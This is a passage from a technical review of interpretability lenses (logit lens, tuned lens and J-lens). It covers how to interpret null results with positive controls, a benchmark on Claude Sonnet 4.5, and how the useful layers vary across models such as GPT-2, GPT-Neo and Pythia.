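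If only the more elaborate lens finds the concept, the logit lens may have missed it, the J-lens may have produced a false positive, or $J_\ell$ may have turned something that usually leads to the word into the word itself. Counting disagreements case by case helps to tell a real advantage from noise. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted the prompts in which each lens detected tokens that the model Minerva-7B had suppressed. In the first third of the layers, the J-lens detected them in 14 prompts and the logit lens in 12. Only the J-lens detected them in 6 of those prompts, and only the logit lens in 4, which is about what two noisy instruments would produce. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the totals were 25 and 21, and all four disagreements favoured the J-lens. The paper describes this as "absolute dominance", which is too strong, since four coin tosses all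 land the same way up one time in eight.

The remaining outcome, a finding that appears only under the logit lens, is less common and easier to misread. It can be a false positive, or the J-lens may have missed something real, because averaging over texts may remove a use of the concept that is specific to this prompt. If the second lens is a tuned lens instead, a miss is unsurprising, because the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer.

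Two lenses can appear to disagree only because their p-values fall on either side of a significance threshold. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested whether giving a model a web page that names one football club lowers the score of a different club the model has already asserted as its answer. In the upper third of Qwen's layers, the drop was significant under the logit lens ($p \leq 0.014$) but not under the J-lens ($p = 0.07$). To show that the lenses disagree, the study would have to test the difference between their readings of the same episodes.

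### The shallow positive control

For a question with many steps, nobody knows whether the model computes a given intermediate, so the question can't serve as its own positive control. A natural control is an easier version that the model answers correctly and that requires the same intermediate but only one or two steps. If the lens can't find the intermediate there, its failure on a five-step question is little evidence that the model doesn't compute it.

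The two-step version is usually the better control. In a one-step version ("Skien is a town in the country of"), the intermediate becomes the answer, so the control is informative only if the lens detects the word in the earlier layers that the study will use. Even then, it tests the lens on a word the model is about to output, not on one it uses only as an intermediate step.

The positive control's sensitivity carries over to the target case only if the two match in everything that affects the reading, including the lens, layers, token position, threshold and kind of token. Published studies show how easily a control can fail to meet these conditions.

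*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used trained probes to look for the step where a chain of reasoning goes wrong, but the probes did not find it. In about half of the traces, the position read as the final step was in an earlier step. Nobody rescored the results with corrected positions, so the paper limits its conclusion to the stored hidden states and notes that hidden states may still encode which step went wrong.

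The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of position. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) applied several scores to the same J-lens readout and found that their peaks were about fifteen layers apart. One score differed by only 0.0001 between rank 1 and rank 25, so it barely changed where the effect was largest. A control that passes on one score therefore does not validate a null on another. The kind of intermediate also matters. Ni and Zou cite earlier work in which models combined two facts internally far more often when the intermediate was a country than when it was a year. A lens could therefore pass a control that uses countries and still fail on years because of how the model handles years.

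Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model computes the country on the way to answering five-step questions such as "The number of letters in the name of the currency of the country containing the town where the author of *Peer Gynt* was born is". The steps lead from the play to Ibsen, Skien, Norway, the krone and finally five. The control questions have two steps, such as "The currency of the country containing the town of Skien is". Both kinds of question end in "is", and the researcher reads that position at layers 20 to 28, counting a success if the country enters the top 100 at any of them. An unrelated country does so in 5% of cases. The model correctly answers all 20 control questions and all 100 five-step questions.

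Suppose first that the logit lens finds the country in 18 of the 20 control questions and in 6 of the 100 five-step ones. If $q$ is the share of five-step questions in which the vector holds the country, the expected number of successes is $100\,[qs + (1-q)f]$. With a sensitivity of 0.9, this is 90 if the vector always holds the country and 5 if it never does. Even with a sensitivity of 0.70, the lower limit of the Wilson interval, the first figure would be 70. The observed 6 is close to the 5 expected for an unrelated country, so the null result is good evidence that these layers rarely hold the country at this position in the same form as for two-step questions.

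Suppose the five-step result is the same, but the lens finds the country in only 2 of the 20 control questions. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the researcher should expect 10 successes if the country is always there and 5 if it never is. Six or fewer successes would occur about 12% of the time even if the model computed the country in every question, so the researcher can't conclude anything about the model from this result. The researcher could try the J-lens on the same control questions and, if it found the country in most of them, use its results on the five-step questions as evidence instead of the logit lens results.

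Ni and Zou encountered something close to the second case. They gave up on reading answer letters when, in a control, the agent's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases.

### A control that failed and then passed

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, encountered both situations in one project, using a trained probe instead of a lens. Gemma-4-31B-it received text descriptions of small graphs and had to choose the better of two possible first actions, A and B. Sion wanted to know whether the vector just before the answer encodes how the unchosen path would have continued. Before probing any model, Sion checked that it could do the task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose correctly in only 9 of 16 easy cases, below the 70% threshold, so Sion did not study it further. If a model chooses almost at random, a failure to find its intermediate steps is hard to interpret.

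The first run of the redesigned experiment gave 47.9% accuracy on the unchosen path, where guessing would give 50%. Sion classified this null as inconclusive because the positive control failed. The control required the probe to pick out a simple label connected with the chosen action from twelve candidates, and it reached only 0.399 against a threshold of 0.80 fixed in advance. Part of the problem was that Sion had selected layer 56 by the probe's performance on the target. That performance was close to chance at every layer, so the selection was close to arbitrary.

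For the second run, Sion collected more data and chose the layer using only the control, on graphs excluded from the final evaluation. At layer 40, the control now reached 0.886, and a second control, on the continuation of the chosen path, reached 0.756. The unchosen path reached 0.521 ($p = 0.18$, interval 0.480 to 0.557).

Sion still does not claim that the model lacks the information, and this caution is justified. Both controls concern the chosen path, which the model may represent more strongly than the one it rejects. The interval is also consistent with a small effect, and Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with about 600 families of graphs would have only a 35% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02. The null result applies to only one ordering of the text. When the rules that distinguished the two versions of a graph came earlier in the prompt, the probe reached 0.703, although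 in that condition the representations of the candidate labels could contain clues. Despite these limits, the second null is much better evidence than the first, even though the two accuracies are almost the same.

### When the control is at fault

A failed control can also mean that the control was badly made. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies what it calls acceptance guards, the tests that researchers or automated systems use to decide whether to accept a proposed finding. One of its experiments concerns sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many learned features. Researchers often label a feature by the word on which it is most active. The experiment tested such labels by ablation, subtracting the feature's contribution and checking whether this worsened the model's predictions of that word more than its other predictions.

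Ablation supported 45% of the labels, compared with 0.5% for matched control features. The other 55% may have been wrong, or the ablation test may have missed real effects. To find out which, the study made positive controls from gradients. For each word, it computed the direction in which a small change most increases the word's logit, then ablated that direction, which should damage predictions of the word. It counted the control as valid in a setting if ablation had the opposite effect in fewer than 10% of cases.

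| Model and layer | Control effects detected | Wrong direction | Control valid | Feature labels supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 | yes | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes | 0.54 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | no | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | no | 0.42 |

In the two Pythia-160M settings, the test detected 90% of the control effects, so a label that failed the ablation test there probably lacks an effect of this size and kind. The study notes that it used the same score to decide whether the controls were valid and to count detections, which inflates the 90%. In the two Pythia-410M settings, the controls failed, so the negative results there lack comparable support.

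The last row shows that the positive control was at fault, not the test. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, the test detected only 7% of the control effects but supported 42% of the actual feature labels, against 2% for matched controls. It could not have supported that many labels if it could detect only 7% of real effects. The gradient directions didn't behave as intended in that model, so they were not known cases of a real effect. A failed positive control makes the null results uninterpretable, but it doesn't invalidate the positive results, which rest on their own comparison with matched controls.

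Even the valid controls cover only one kind of effect. The study also tested features by activating them where they were normally silent, instead of removing them, and this supported 100 of the 222 labels that ablation had not supported. Some of the 100 may be false positives because the activation test had no matched controls, but the null results from ablation still don't refute the 222 labels.

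### What a passed control leaves open

The shallow control shows that the lens can detect the intermediate in easy questions. Expecting the same sensitivity in harder ones assumes that the model represents the intermediate in much the same way in both, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

The model may represent the concept more weakly in a five-step question, because the vector must also hold four other steps. In the simplified model of the vocabulary used earlier, a concept with a cosine of 0.7 scores 4.2 and ranks about 3rd. If the concept were a third weaker, its score would drop to 2.8 and its rank to about 330. A top-100 test would then go from near-certain success to a null, even though the concept's direction had not changed. Recording ranks in both sets of questions helps detect this, because a concept that has only weakened should still rank well above an unrelated one.

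The model may also compute the intermediate answer later than the layers being read. If a country depends on a town, and the town depends on an author, the country can't appear until the model has worked out the earlier steps. Ni and Zou cite research in which models resolved the intermediate answer of a two-step question too late for the second step to use it. Layers chosen on two-step questions may therefore be too early for five-step ones. Reading more layers reduces this risk if the negative control uses the same wider range.

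A model may also have seen "Skien" and "krone" together often enough to connect them without computing "Norway". A correct answer to such a question does not make it a case of known presence. If a fifth of the control answers come from shortcuts like this, a lens with a true sensitivity of 0.9 will find the intermediate in only about 73% of the controls, and the researcher will underestimate the lens. The lens may also find "Norway" because the word is associated with Skien, whether or not the model uses it, and the researcher will then overestimate the lens's ability to find intermediates that the model has computed. An intervention like the swap of "spider" for "ant" is a more direct way to confirm that the control contains the intermediate.

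By contrast, the model may take a shortcut on the five-step questions themselves. If it gets from *Peer Gynt* to the krone without identifying the country along the way, the null result is correct, and the researcher has learned that the model skips that step.

### A series over task depth

Most studies either run no control or compare an easy task with a hard one. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) followed the same kind of intermediate result from two steps to 31. They studied CODI, a method for training models to reason in vectors instead of words. A CODI model learns from step-by-step written solutions, but when it answers, it produces a fixed number of "latent thoughts" between the question and the answer. Liang and Pan trained small CODI transformers, by default with three layers and six latent thoughts.

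The task is arithmetic with remainders. The model receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and must compute a chain of states:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

A task with $n$ steps has $n+1$ inputs, intermediates $s_2$ to $s_n$, and the answer $s_{n+1}$. Each state is a number from 0 to 49, so the true value of every intermediate is known and has its own token. This avoids two common difficulties with factual questions.

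| Steps | Intermediates | What the logit lens found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $s_2$ | $s_2$ at all six latent thoughts, with a mean probability of 0.36 to 0.71 |
| 3 | $s_2$, $s_3$ | both in most settings, $s_2$ early and $s_3$ near the end; in some settings only $s_3$ |
| 4 or more | $s_2$ to $s_n$ | reliably only $s_n$, sometimes $s_{n-1}$ as well |

The control passes at two and three steps, but from four steps on the lens no longer finds the early intermediates. Several results suggest that they are absent rather than missed by the lens. Linear probes, which can read a state along any direction, did not recover them in the longer tasks either. Liang and Pan also looked at the input positions, in case the states were there instead of in the latent thoughts. The logit lens did find a full chain of intermediates in a standard transformer trained on the same task without latent thoughts, so it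 can read such a chain when a model of this size has one. Giving CODI up to 20 latent thoughts did not reliably restore the missing states.

The arithmetic also makes them less necessary. If $x_t$ shares a factor with 50, multiplying by it sends different states to the same result. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible values, which loses most of the information about the earlier steps. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50. A model can therefore often get the answer from the last few steps and a rough summary of the rest.

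However, in an activation patching experiment, Liang and Pan changed one input, which made the model fail, and then replaced an internal vector with the one from the unchanged run. Restoring vectors at certain latent thoughts recovered some accuracy even when the changed input came early in a long chain, though less than for later inputs. The latent thoughts must therefore carry something that depends on the early inputs. But $s_n$ also depends on those inputs, so it could explain the recovery even if the latent thoughts carried no trace of $s_2$.

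The two-step task also shows how much a result depends on the position examined. The model sends the last input, $x_3$, directly to the end of the sequence. A probe recovered $x_3$ almost perfectly there, and when $x_3$ was changed, patching the answer position after the second layer restored accuracy completely. But $x_3$ could not be decoded from any of the latent thoughts, and patching them recovered no accuracy. A researcher who examined only the latent thoughts might have concluded that the model ignores $x_3$.

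The series is better evidence for absence than most logit-lens nulls, mainly because the probe results match it, but it has weaknesses. The reported probabilities are averages over all layers, which can hide a state that appears at only one. They also include questions that the model got wrong, and in the longest setting with modulus 50, CODI's accuracy over all lengths was only 44%. With the prime modulus 41, where no information is lost between steps, even $s_n$ disappeared. But accuracy there was 9%, and there is little reason to expect a model that can't do the task to contain its intermediate steps.

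Another gap in the control is that Liang and Pan trained a separate model for each task depth, so the lens found $s_2$ in a different model from the ones that produced the nulls. Since the training for longer tasks also included short sequences, they could have run the lens on two-step problems in those same models.

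## Tests on prompts whose hidden step is known

Liang and Pan knew every intermediate their models had to compute because they designed the task and trained the models. For a commercial model answering ordinary questions, the nearest equivalent is a collection of prompts whose hidden step researchers know in advance. Gurnee and colleagues assembled such a collection and used it to compare the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts serve as a large set of shallow positive controls, so the results give direct evidence of how often each lens misses a concept the model needs.

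### Six sets of prompts

The benchmark covers multi-hop facts, word associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. The paper also gives the example "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", where the intermediates are 21 and 42. In another example, after the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model already represents "fight" as the rhyme for the end of the next line.

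For each prompt, the researchers fixed a single-token intermediate in advance and chose one token position to read. The prompts come with *jacobian-lens*, the code Anthropic released alongside the paper, and its documentation describes them as synthetic and written by Anthropic. So the company that made the model and the lens also wrote the test, but anyone can run it on an open model.

The score builds on pass@k, the share of intermediates that enter the top $k$ at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for a range of $k$, plotted it against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve. They scaled the area so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. A short calculation shows what this rewards. Let $r$ be the best rank that an intermediate reaches at any layer, and $K$ the largest $k$ on the plot. The word counts as a success at every $k$ from $r$ upwards, so it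 contributes approximately

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

to the area, or nothing if $r$ is larger than $K$. The lens's score is the average of these contributions. If $K$ were 1,000, a best rank of 1 would contribute 1, a rank of 10 would contribute 0.67 and a rank of 100 would contribute 0.33.

This is a sensible way to rank lenses, but it doesn't give the sensitivity a researcher needs to interpret a null. Suppose lens A ranks half of the intermediates first and the rest beyond 1,000, while lens B ranks every intermediate 32nd. Both score about 0.5, but with a top-10 threshold, lens A has a sensitivity of 0.5 and lens B has a sensitivity of zero. The choice of summary can also affect which lens looks better. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a partial replication that used the harmonic mean of the ranks instead. On that measure, where lower is better, lens A would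 score about 2 and lens B 32.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored lower than both, and on associations and poetry it found almost none of the intermediates. In those two sets, the lenses are read at a period or a newline, where the next token has little to do with the subject, so a lens trained to reproduce the model's next-token predictions is unlikely to show the intermediate.

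Because the tuned lens fails on associations and poetry, the logit lens's successes there must come mainly from before the last layers. In the last layers, all three lenses come close to the model's own output, and the any-layer rule counts those layers too, so all three get credit whenever the intermediate ranks well in the output. If that had happened often on these two sets, the tuned lens would have succeeded too. On the other four sets, some successes may come from the output itself, which would make the lenses look more alike than they are in the middle of the model.

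### From "color" to "Mars" to "red"

Gurnee and colleagues also printed the top token of each lens, layer by layer, for six prompts. They read 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100 by depth, so "layer 58" is 58% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Neighbouring readings are about four points apart.

One of the prompts is the "Mars" question, on which the tuned lens skipped ahead to "red", starting at layer 38. The J-lens gives "color" in the lower part of the useful range, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 its top tokens are fragments such as "vah", "valea" and "general". Somewhere between layers 38 and 58, a researcher could draw three different conclusions from the same vector. With the J-lens, they could conclude that the model is working out what kind of thing the question asks for, with the logit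 lens that the vector contains nothing legible, and with the tuned lens that the model already has the answer.

On the Gemma spider prompt, the logit lens's early lists contained plausible next words, so competition from them is a reasonable explanation for the missing "spider". But a list containing "vah", which hardly ever continues a sentence, fits better with a mismatch between the layer's directions and the unembedding. Such a list also lets researchers see that something is wrong. They get no such warning when the output is fluent but lacks the target, as with the tuned lens's "red".

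The other prompts show how much the gap between the J-lens and the logit lens varies:

| Prompt | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | "opposite", then "big" or "large", then the Chinese answer; also "Chinese" | the same sequence, without "Chinese" at the layer below |
| Mental arithmetic | "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" | "nine", then "seven" |
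| Sequence of a fluorescent protein | a coherent series of intermediates | largely noise throughout |
| Face drawn in text characters | a coherent series of intermediates | largely noise throughout |

The logit lens fails on the protein and the face even in the upper layers, where it worked well on "Mars" and "nine". Success on factual questions is therefore a poor control for a study of protein sequences. The lens may fail because the next token in these prompts is another letter of the sequence or a blank space. The model doesn't need to output what the protein does until someone asks, perhaps hundreds of tokens later.

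Gurnee and colleagues chose the six prompts to illustrate the logit lens's poor performance in earlier layers and the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead, so the examples don't show how common either problem is. The benchmark gives a better idea. On multi-hop facts, the logit lens looks considerably better in the benchmark than in the Mars example because of the any-layer rule, which gives a lens that first shows "Mars" at layer 62 the same credit as one that shows it at layer 46.

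### Agreement at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses with one another at each layer to find where they diverge. They measured the cosine similarity between the directions that two lenses assign to the same token, averaged over the vocabulary. They also ran the lenses on ordinary text and measured how often two of them gave the same top token and how far apart their full distributions were, using a symmetric version of KL divergence. The results fall into four ranges, and the last two columns of the table show what each range implies for a study that looks for an intermediate and doesn't find it.

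| Depth | Agreement between logit lens and J-lens | Logit-lens null | J-lens null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | almost none | uninformative | uninformative |
| about 38–58% | low, although their directions become similar | very weak evidence | some evidence, if a positive control passes |
| about 62–92% | rises steadily | some evidence, if a positive control passes | some evidence, if a positive control passes |
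| above 92% | nearly complete | expected even if the model used the concept | expected even if the model used the concept |

The ranges have no gaps between them, because 33 and 38 are neighbouring readings, as are 58 and 62. With readings this far apart, the boundaries could be off by a few percent of the model's depth.

In the first third of the model, no two lenses agree on their readouts. The logit lens and the tuned lens assign similar directions to each token there, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but only because the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity at these depths. This similarity doesn't show that either lens is useful. The J-lens's directions are nearly perpendicular to those of the other two. They also occupy only a small part of the space, so the directions for different tokens lie close together and the lens barely distinguishes them.

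Several other measurements point to the same boundary. Below about layer 38, the J-lens's scores are spread over the vocabulary much as random scores would be, and its top word stays the same from one position to the next hardly more often than in shuffled text. Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations. The J-lens may be unable to read what these layers contain, or the layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words. Measurements made with the J-lens can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, but Yan and colleagues' finding that the J-lens's errors grow with distance from the output favours the first.

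Gurnee and colleagues tested the boundary without using the J-lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country name, the vector with which the model starts, with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. As they varied the proportions of the mixture, the activation in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. This shows that something changes in the model at that depth, so the boundary is probably not just an artefact of the lens. But the experiment doesn't show that earlier layers contain no words. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers. A positive finding in the first third of the layers can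 therefore be meaningful, but a null result there isn't evidence about an intermediate or about the model.

Between about layers 38 and 58, the J-lens's directions move closer to those of the logit lens, but the two lenses' distributions remain about as far apart as anywhere in the model. In these layers, the J-lens most often picks up concepts that the logit lens misses. If the logit lens doesn't reproduce a J-lens finding from this range, that is what one would expect whether the finding is genuine or false. A logit-lens check restricted to these layers can therefore support a finding, but a failed check is little evidence against it.

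Between about 62 and 92, the logit lens begins to show intermediates, and its lists grow steadily more like those of the J-lens. The tuned lens remains different from both, presumably because it still shows the eventual output. A null result from the logit lens in this range deserves attention, as long as the lens finds similar content in a control. The protein example shows why the control is necessary.

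In the last few layers, the three lenses converge on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, and applied the J-lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". "Orange" was the top token over a range of layers, but in the final layers the top token was "edly", the rest of the word. Reading only those final layers would give a null result for "orange" under every lens, even though the J-lens showed it clearly in the layers shortly before.

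Even in the best range, a J-lens null doesn't prove that information is absent. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret the top tokens, and they don't know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise. The lens also misses information that the model uses without putting it into words, as it did with the adjective. When Sonnet 4.5 continued eleven passages with fixed line widths, it broke the lines at roughly the right column, which requires tracking the character count. Yet numbers almost never appeared among the J-lens's top tokens until the researchers asked for the length of a line.

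### The worst predictor of the next word

The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the model.

The J-lens predicts the next token poorly because a readout that correctly shows an intermediate step gives less probability to the model's output. Suppose the model will say "red" with probability 0.9, but the lens ranks the intermediate "Mars" first and gives "red" a probability of only 0.01. The term for "red" alone adds about 5.8 bits to the KL divergence between the model's output and the readout. The J-lens also averages over later positions, so it gives weight to words the model may say several sentences later. Gurnee and colleagues call the poor score "a feature rather than a defect", citing the benchmark, on which the best predictor of the output was the worst at showing intermediates.

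The argument is sound, but it depends on the benchmark, because poor next-token prediction is compatible with both a good readout of hidden steps and no readout at all. A lens that returned random words would predict the next token even worse, and in the first third of the model the J-lens isn't far from that.

The best lens for interpreting a null result depends on what the researcher is looking for. To test whether the model has settled on its answer by the middle layers, the researcher looks for an output word. The tuned lens is better for this than the J-lens, which may miss the word only because it is showing something else. For an intermediate step, however, a null from the tuned lens is weaker evidence than a null from either of the other two lenses.

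### Problems with success at any layer

The any-layer rule makes the benchmark a lenient test. Gurnee and colleagues give an idea of how lenient with an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 read long lists of unrelated words. They applied the J-lens at each comma and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25. About six of the words read so far were present at some layer of the useful range, but only one or two were present at any single layer. A study that applies a lens at one layer therefore can't assume it is as sensitive as a study that applies it at all layers.

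The rule also favors the logit lens over the J-lens. By the ranges above, the logit lens works at about eight of the 25 sampled layers and the J-lens at about fourteen. If an intermediate stays in the residual stream until the upper layers, both lenses can find it, and finding it earlier doesn't improve the J-lens's result. The review suggests this usually happens, since the intermediates are "likely still around in late layers", where the logit lens is a better approximation. That would explain why the present-token versions of the J-lens beat the logit lens only slightly on the benchmark but looked better in earlier layers.

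A present-token version of the J-lens still corrects for rotation and differs only in not looking ahead to later tokens. If this version loses most of the J-lens's advantage, the benchmark provides little evidence that the logit lens gives false nulls because directions rotate. Rotation is still important, because it matters most in the layers where the any-layer rule hides its effect. The reviewer draws a sharper contrast between the variants than Gurnee and colleagues, who describe them as fairly consistent.

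The margins on the individual sets only partly fit this account. In the poetry prompts, the model doesn't output the planned rhyme until the end of the next line, and the J-lens's lead is substantial. But the association prompts also end at a position where the next token is uninformative, and the lead there is modest. A better test would report pass@k separately for layers 38 to 58 and 62 to 92. Yan and colleagues' count partly serves this purpose because it covers every layer, so a lens scores higher if it finds the intermediate early.

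Pass@k measures how often a lens finds the intended word but doesn't penalise it for finding words that shouldn't be there. A lens that ranked all colours and planets highly on every prompt would do well on the Mars question. Gurnee and colleagues' text-copying experiments provide some reassurance about the J-lens. The target item or sum ranked first at some layer and position in almost none of the trials where the model wasn't asked to think of it, compared with a substantial share of those where it was. This is a useful negative control, but it uses the strictest possible threshold. False positives will be more common at $k = 100$, as Ni and Zou found.

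The benchmark also assumes that the model computes the intermediate step instead of taking a shortcut. If it takes a shortcut, the scores will underestimate each lens's sensitivity, but the comparison between lenses is still fair because all the lenses are tested on the same prompts. Interventions on the same kinds of prompt show that the intermediate step often affects the answer.

This problem gets worse on a less capable model. The reviewer, who used Qwen 3.6 27B, had to write new prompts that the model could solve, and advises anyone repeating the test to match its difficulty to the model. The multilingual and typo results held up, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. The reviewer thinks mistakes in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures. The association score looked poor because the dataset accepted only one word as correct, but when the reviewer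 inspected the lists, relevant words ranked much higher than others. A researcher who saw only the score would have recorded a null result for a concept that was visible in the readout.

Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens "a very useful tool" in practice and report that, in the layers where it works, it captures much of the same content as the J-lens. They rate it above the tuned lens for studying hidden steps. Its null results are better evidence of absence when the content would last into the layers where the lens is readable. "Mars" and "nine" were still present in those layers. "Color" and "arithmetic" ranked first in the J-lens's lists at lower layers but never ranked first in the logit lens's. A logit-lens null is therefore the weakest evidence of absence for concepts that a model uses only briefly, to identify what kind of problem it has.

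For such concepts, running the J-lens as well takes a modest amount of compute. When fitted on ten text samples instead of a thousand, it still beat both other lenses on the benchmark. The reviewer fitted a version for a much larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, from four samples in about an hour on eight H200 processors.

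## How the useful layers differ between models

Nothing about the logit lens guarantees that the depth ranges found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 will hold for other models, since training doesn't force a model to keep concepts in the same directions from layer to layer.

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 largely does so anyway. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, the penalty is 10 for ten changes of size 1, but 100 for a single change of size 10. These are only tendencies, and they may be stronger in some models than in others.

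### From GPT-2 to GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to the post about a new notebook, which tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL. Some of them became much easier to interpret with a modified readout. Belrose and colleagues report that the plain lens had failed to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo family, and that the modification keeps the model's last layer:

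$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)))$$

Here $F_L(h_\ell)$ is what the last layer adds when it receives the intermediate vector directly. If the last layer turns the vector much of the way towards the output words, this version includes that step.

Keeping the last layer helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, on a passage from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need". Even with the last layer kept, the top tokens became interpretable only from layer 21, while the tuned lens gave interpretable tokens earlier. The figure of 21 comes from the top-1 tokens for a single passage, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't establish a precise boundary.

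The logit lens failed in a different way on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, where it often ranked the input token first. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist had found that the readout almost never resembled the input after the first layer. A researcher who had only used GPT-2 would have no reason to expect the input word to outrank an intermediate in BLOOM.

Belrose and colleagues measured a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and it lasted until the very end of the network. A bias of this size means that the lens underestimated the probability of words the model tends to output by a factor of about 16 to 32, as a geometric average. A study that looks for words above a fixed probability would miss many of them for this reason alone. Comparing a word's probability under the lens with its probability on unrelated prompts removes a constant bias of this kind.

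Belrose and colleagues measured the drift between two layers by the similarity of their covariance matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

The value is 1 if the two covariance matrices have the same shape. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the result, so the gradual drift is visible only when they are excluded. Belrose and colleagues then applied the tuned lens's correction for one layer at another and measured how much its predictions worsened. They worsened only slightly between neighbouring layers, and more where the covariances differed more (the rank correlation between covariance similarity and the worsening was −0.78). If a correction fitted to one layer can fail at a distant layer of the same model, there is little reason to expect a layer range from one model to fit another.

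A failure of the logit lens can look like a difference between models. Halawi and colleagues used the lens to study prompts whose worked examples have wrong labels. They found that early layers often gave better predictions than the final output, as if later layers copied the mistakes. Their method doesn't work on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, because the logit lens predicts too poorly on those models. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the analysis with the tuned lens, they found a similar pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where performance peaked at an early layer and fell to the random baseline by the last. A researcher using only the logit lens might have concluded that these models lack the effect.

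Even within the Pythia family, whose models share their architecture, data and code, the quality of the logit lens's predictions varied more between models than the tuned lens's did. Within a single model, the task also matters. Belrose and colleagues compared how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing with how late in training the model had settled on that answer. With the logit lens, the rank correlation was 0.51 on a set of science questions but −0.34 on a task of spotting duplicate questions. With the tuned lens, it was 0.53 and 0.59. The logit lens did better than the tuned lens on three of the eleven tasks. Barez and colleagues add that when a model has to continue a complex pattern from earlier in the text, the readout can stay flat until the last few layers.

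### How later studies choose their layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treated the logit lens's failure in early layers as well established. It found that the top-ranked tokens in those layers mostly came from outside the thousand most common, and suggested that this is because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside that thousand. A readout that ranks tokens more or less at random should produce the same pattern.

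*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) measured an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 for the logit lens in the middle layers, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned linear lens. In one example, the model had to supply "worst" as the counterpart of "best". The logit lens showed the steps only in the last three layers (9 to 11), while the tuned lens showed them six layers earlier. Some of that difference may come from the tuned lens's tendency to predict the final output early, since "worst" is the answer.

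Other studies leave out the layers that look unreadable. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, reads only the last ten layers, where examples show fragments of words in Latin letters. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), models label news items with an answer letter. The top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word instead of a letter, so the paper looks for its signal in the upper layers.

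Inspecting examples is a reasonable way to find layers where the lens shows something, but it doesn't measure how sensitive the lens is there. A fixed number of layers carries over especially badly between models, since ten layers are nearly a third of a 32-layer model but an eighth of an 80-layer one.

### A test on GPT-2 that the J-lens lost

The logit lens sometimes outperforms the J-lens. In 2026, one forum author compared the two on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer they were practically tied, with reported ranks of 220 for the logit lens and 221 for the J-lens, which, taken literally, would still put the logit lens slightly ahead.

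The main test measured how each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 predicted next, using 60 prompts held out from the fitting. In the small model, the J-lens gave that token a median rank in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two layers. The logit lens gave it a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer.

The author checked the code in two ways. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly. Its gradients also matched the effects of small changes to the network, with a relative error below one in a million. These checks make a programming mistake less likely, but they don't show that the average Jacobian was a good estimate.

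The first fit used 30 text sequences, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand. Too little data is probably not the main explanation, because a second fit on 150 sequences hardly changed the result, and on Sonnet 4.5 a J-lens fitted on only ten samples still won its benchmark. Leaving the first positions of each sequence out of the fit mattered much more. The J-lens's average rank in early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 with the first 16 positions left out, and to 408 with the first 32 left out. It still lost at every layer, but 32 was the largest number tried and the rank was still improving, so we can't tell from this test how well a carefully fitted J-lens would do on GPT-2.

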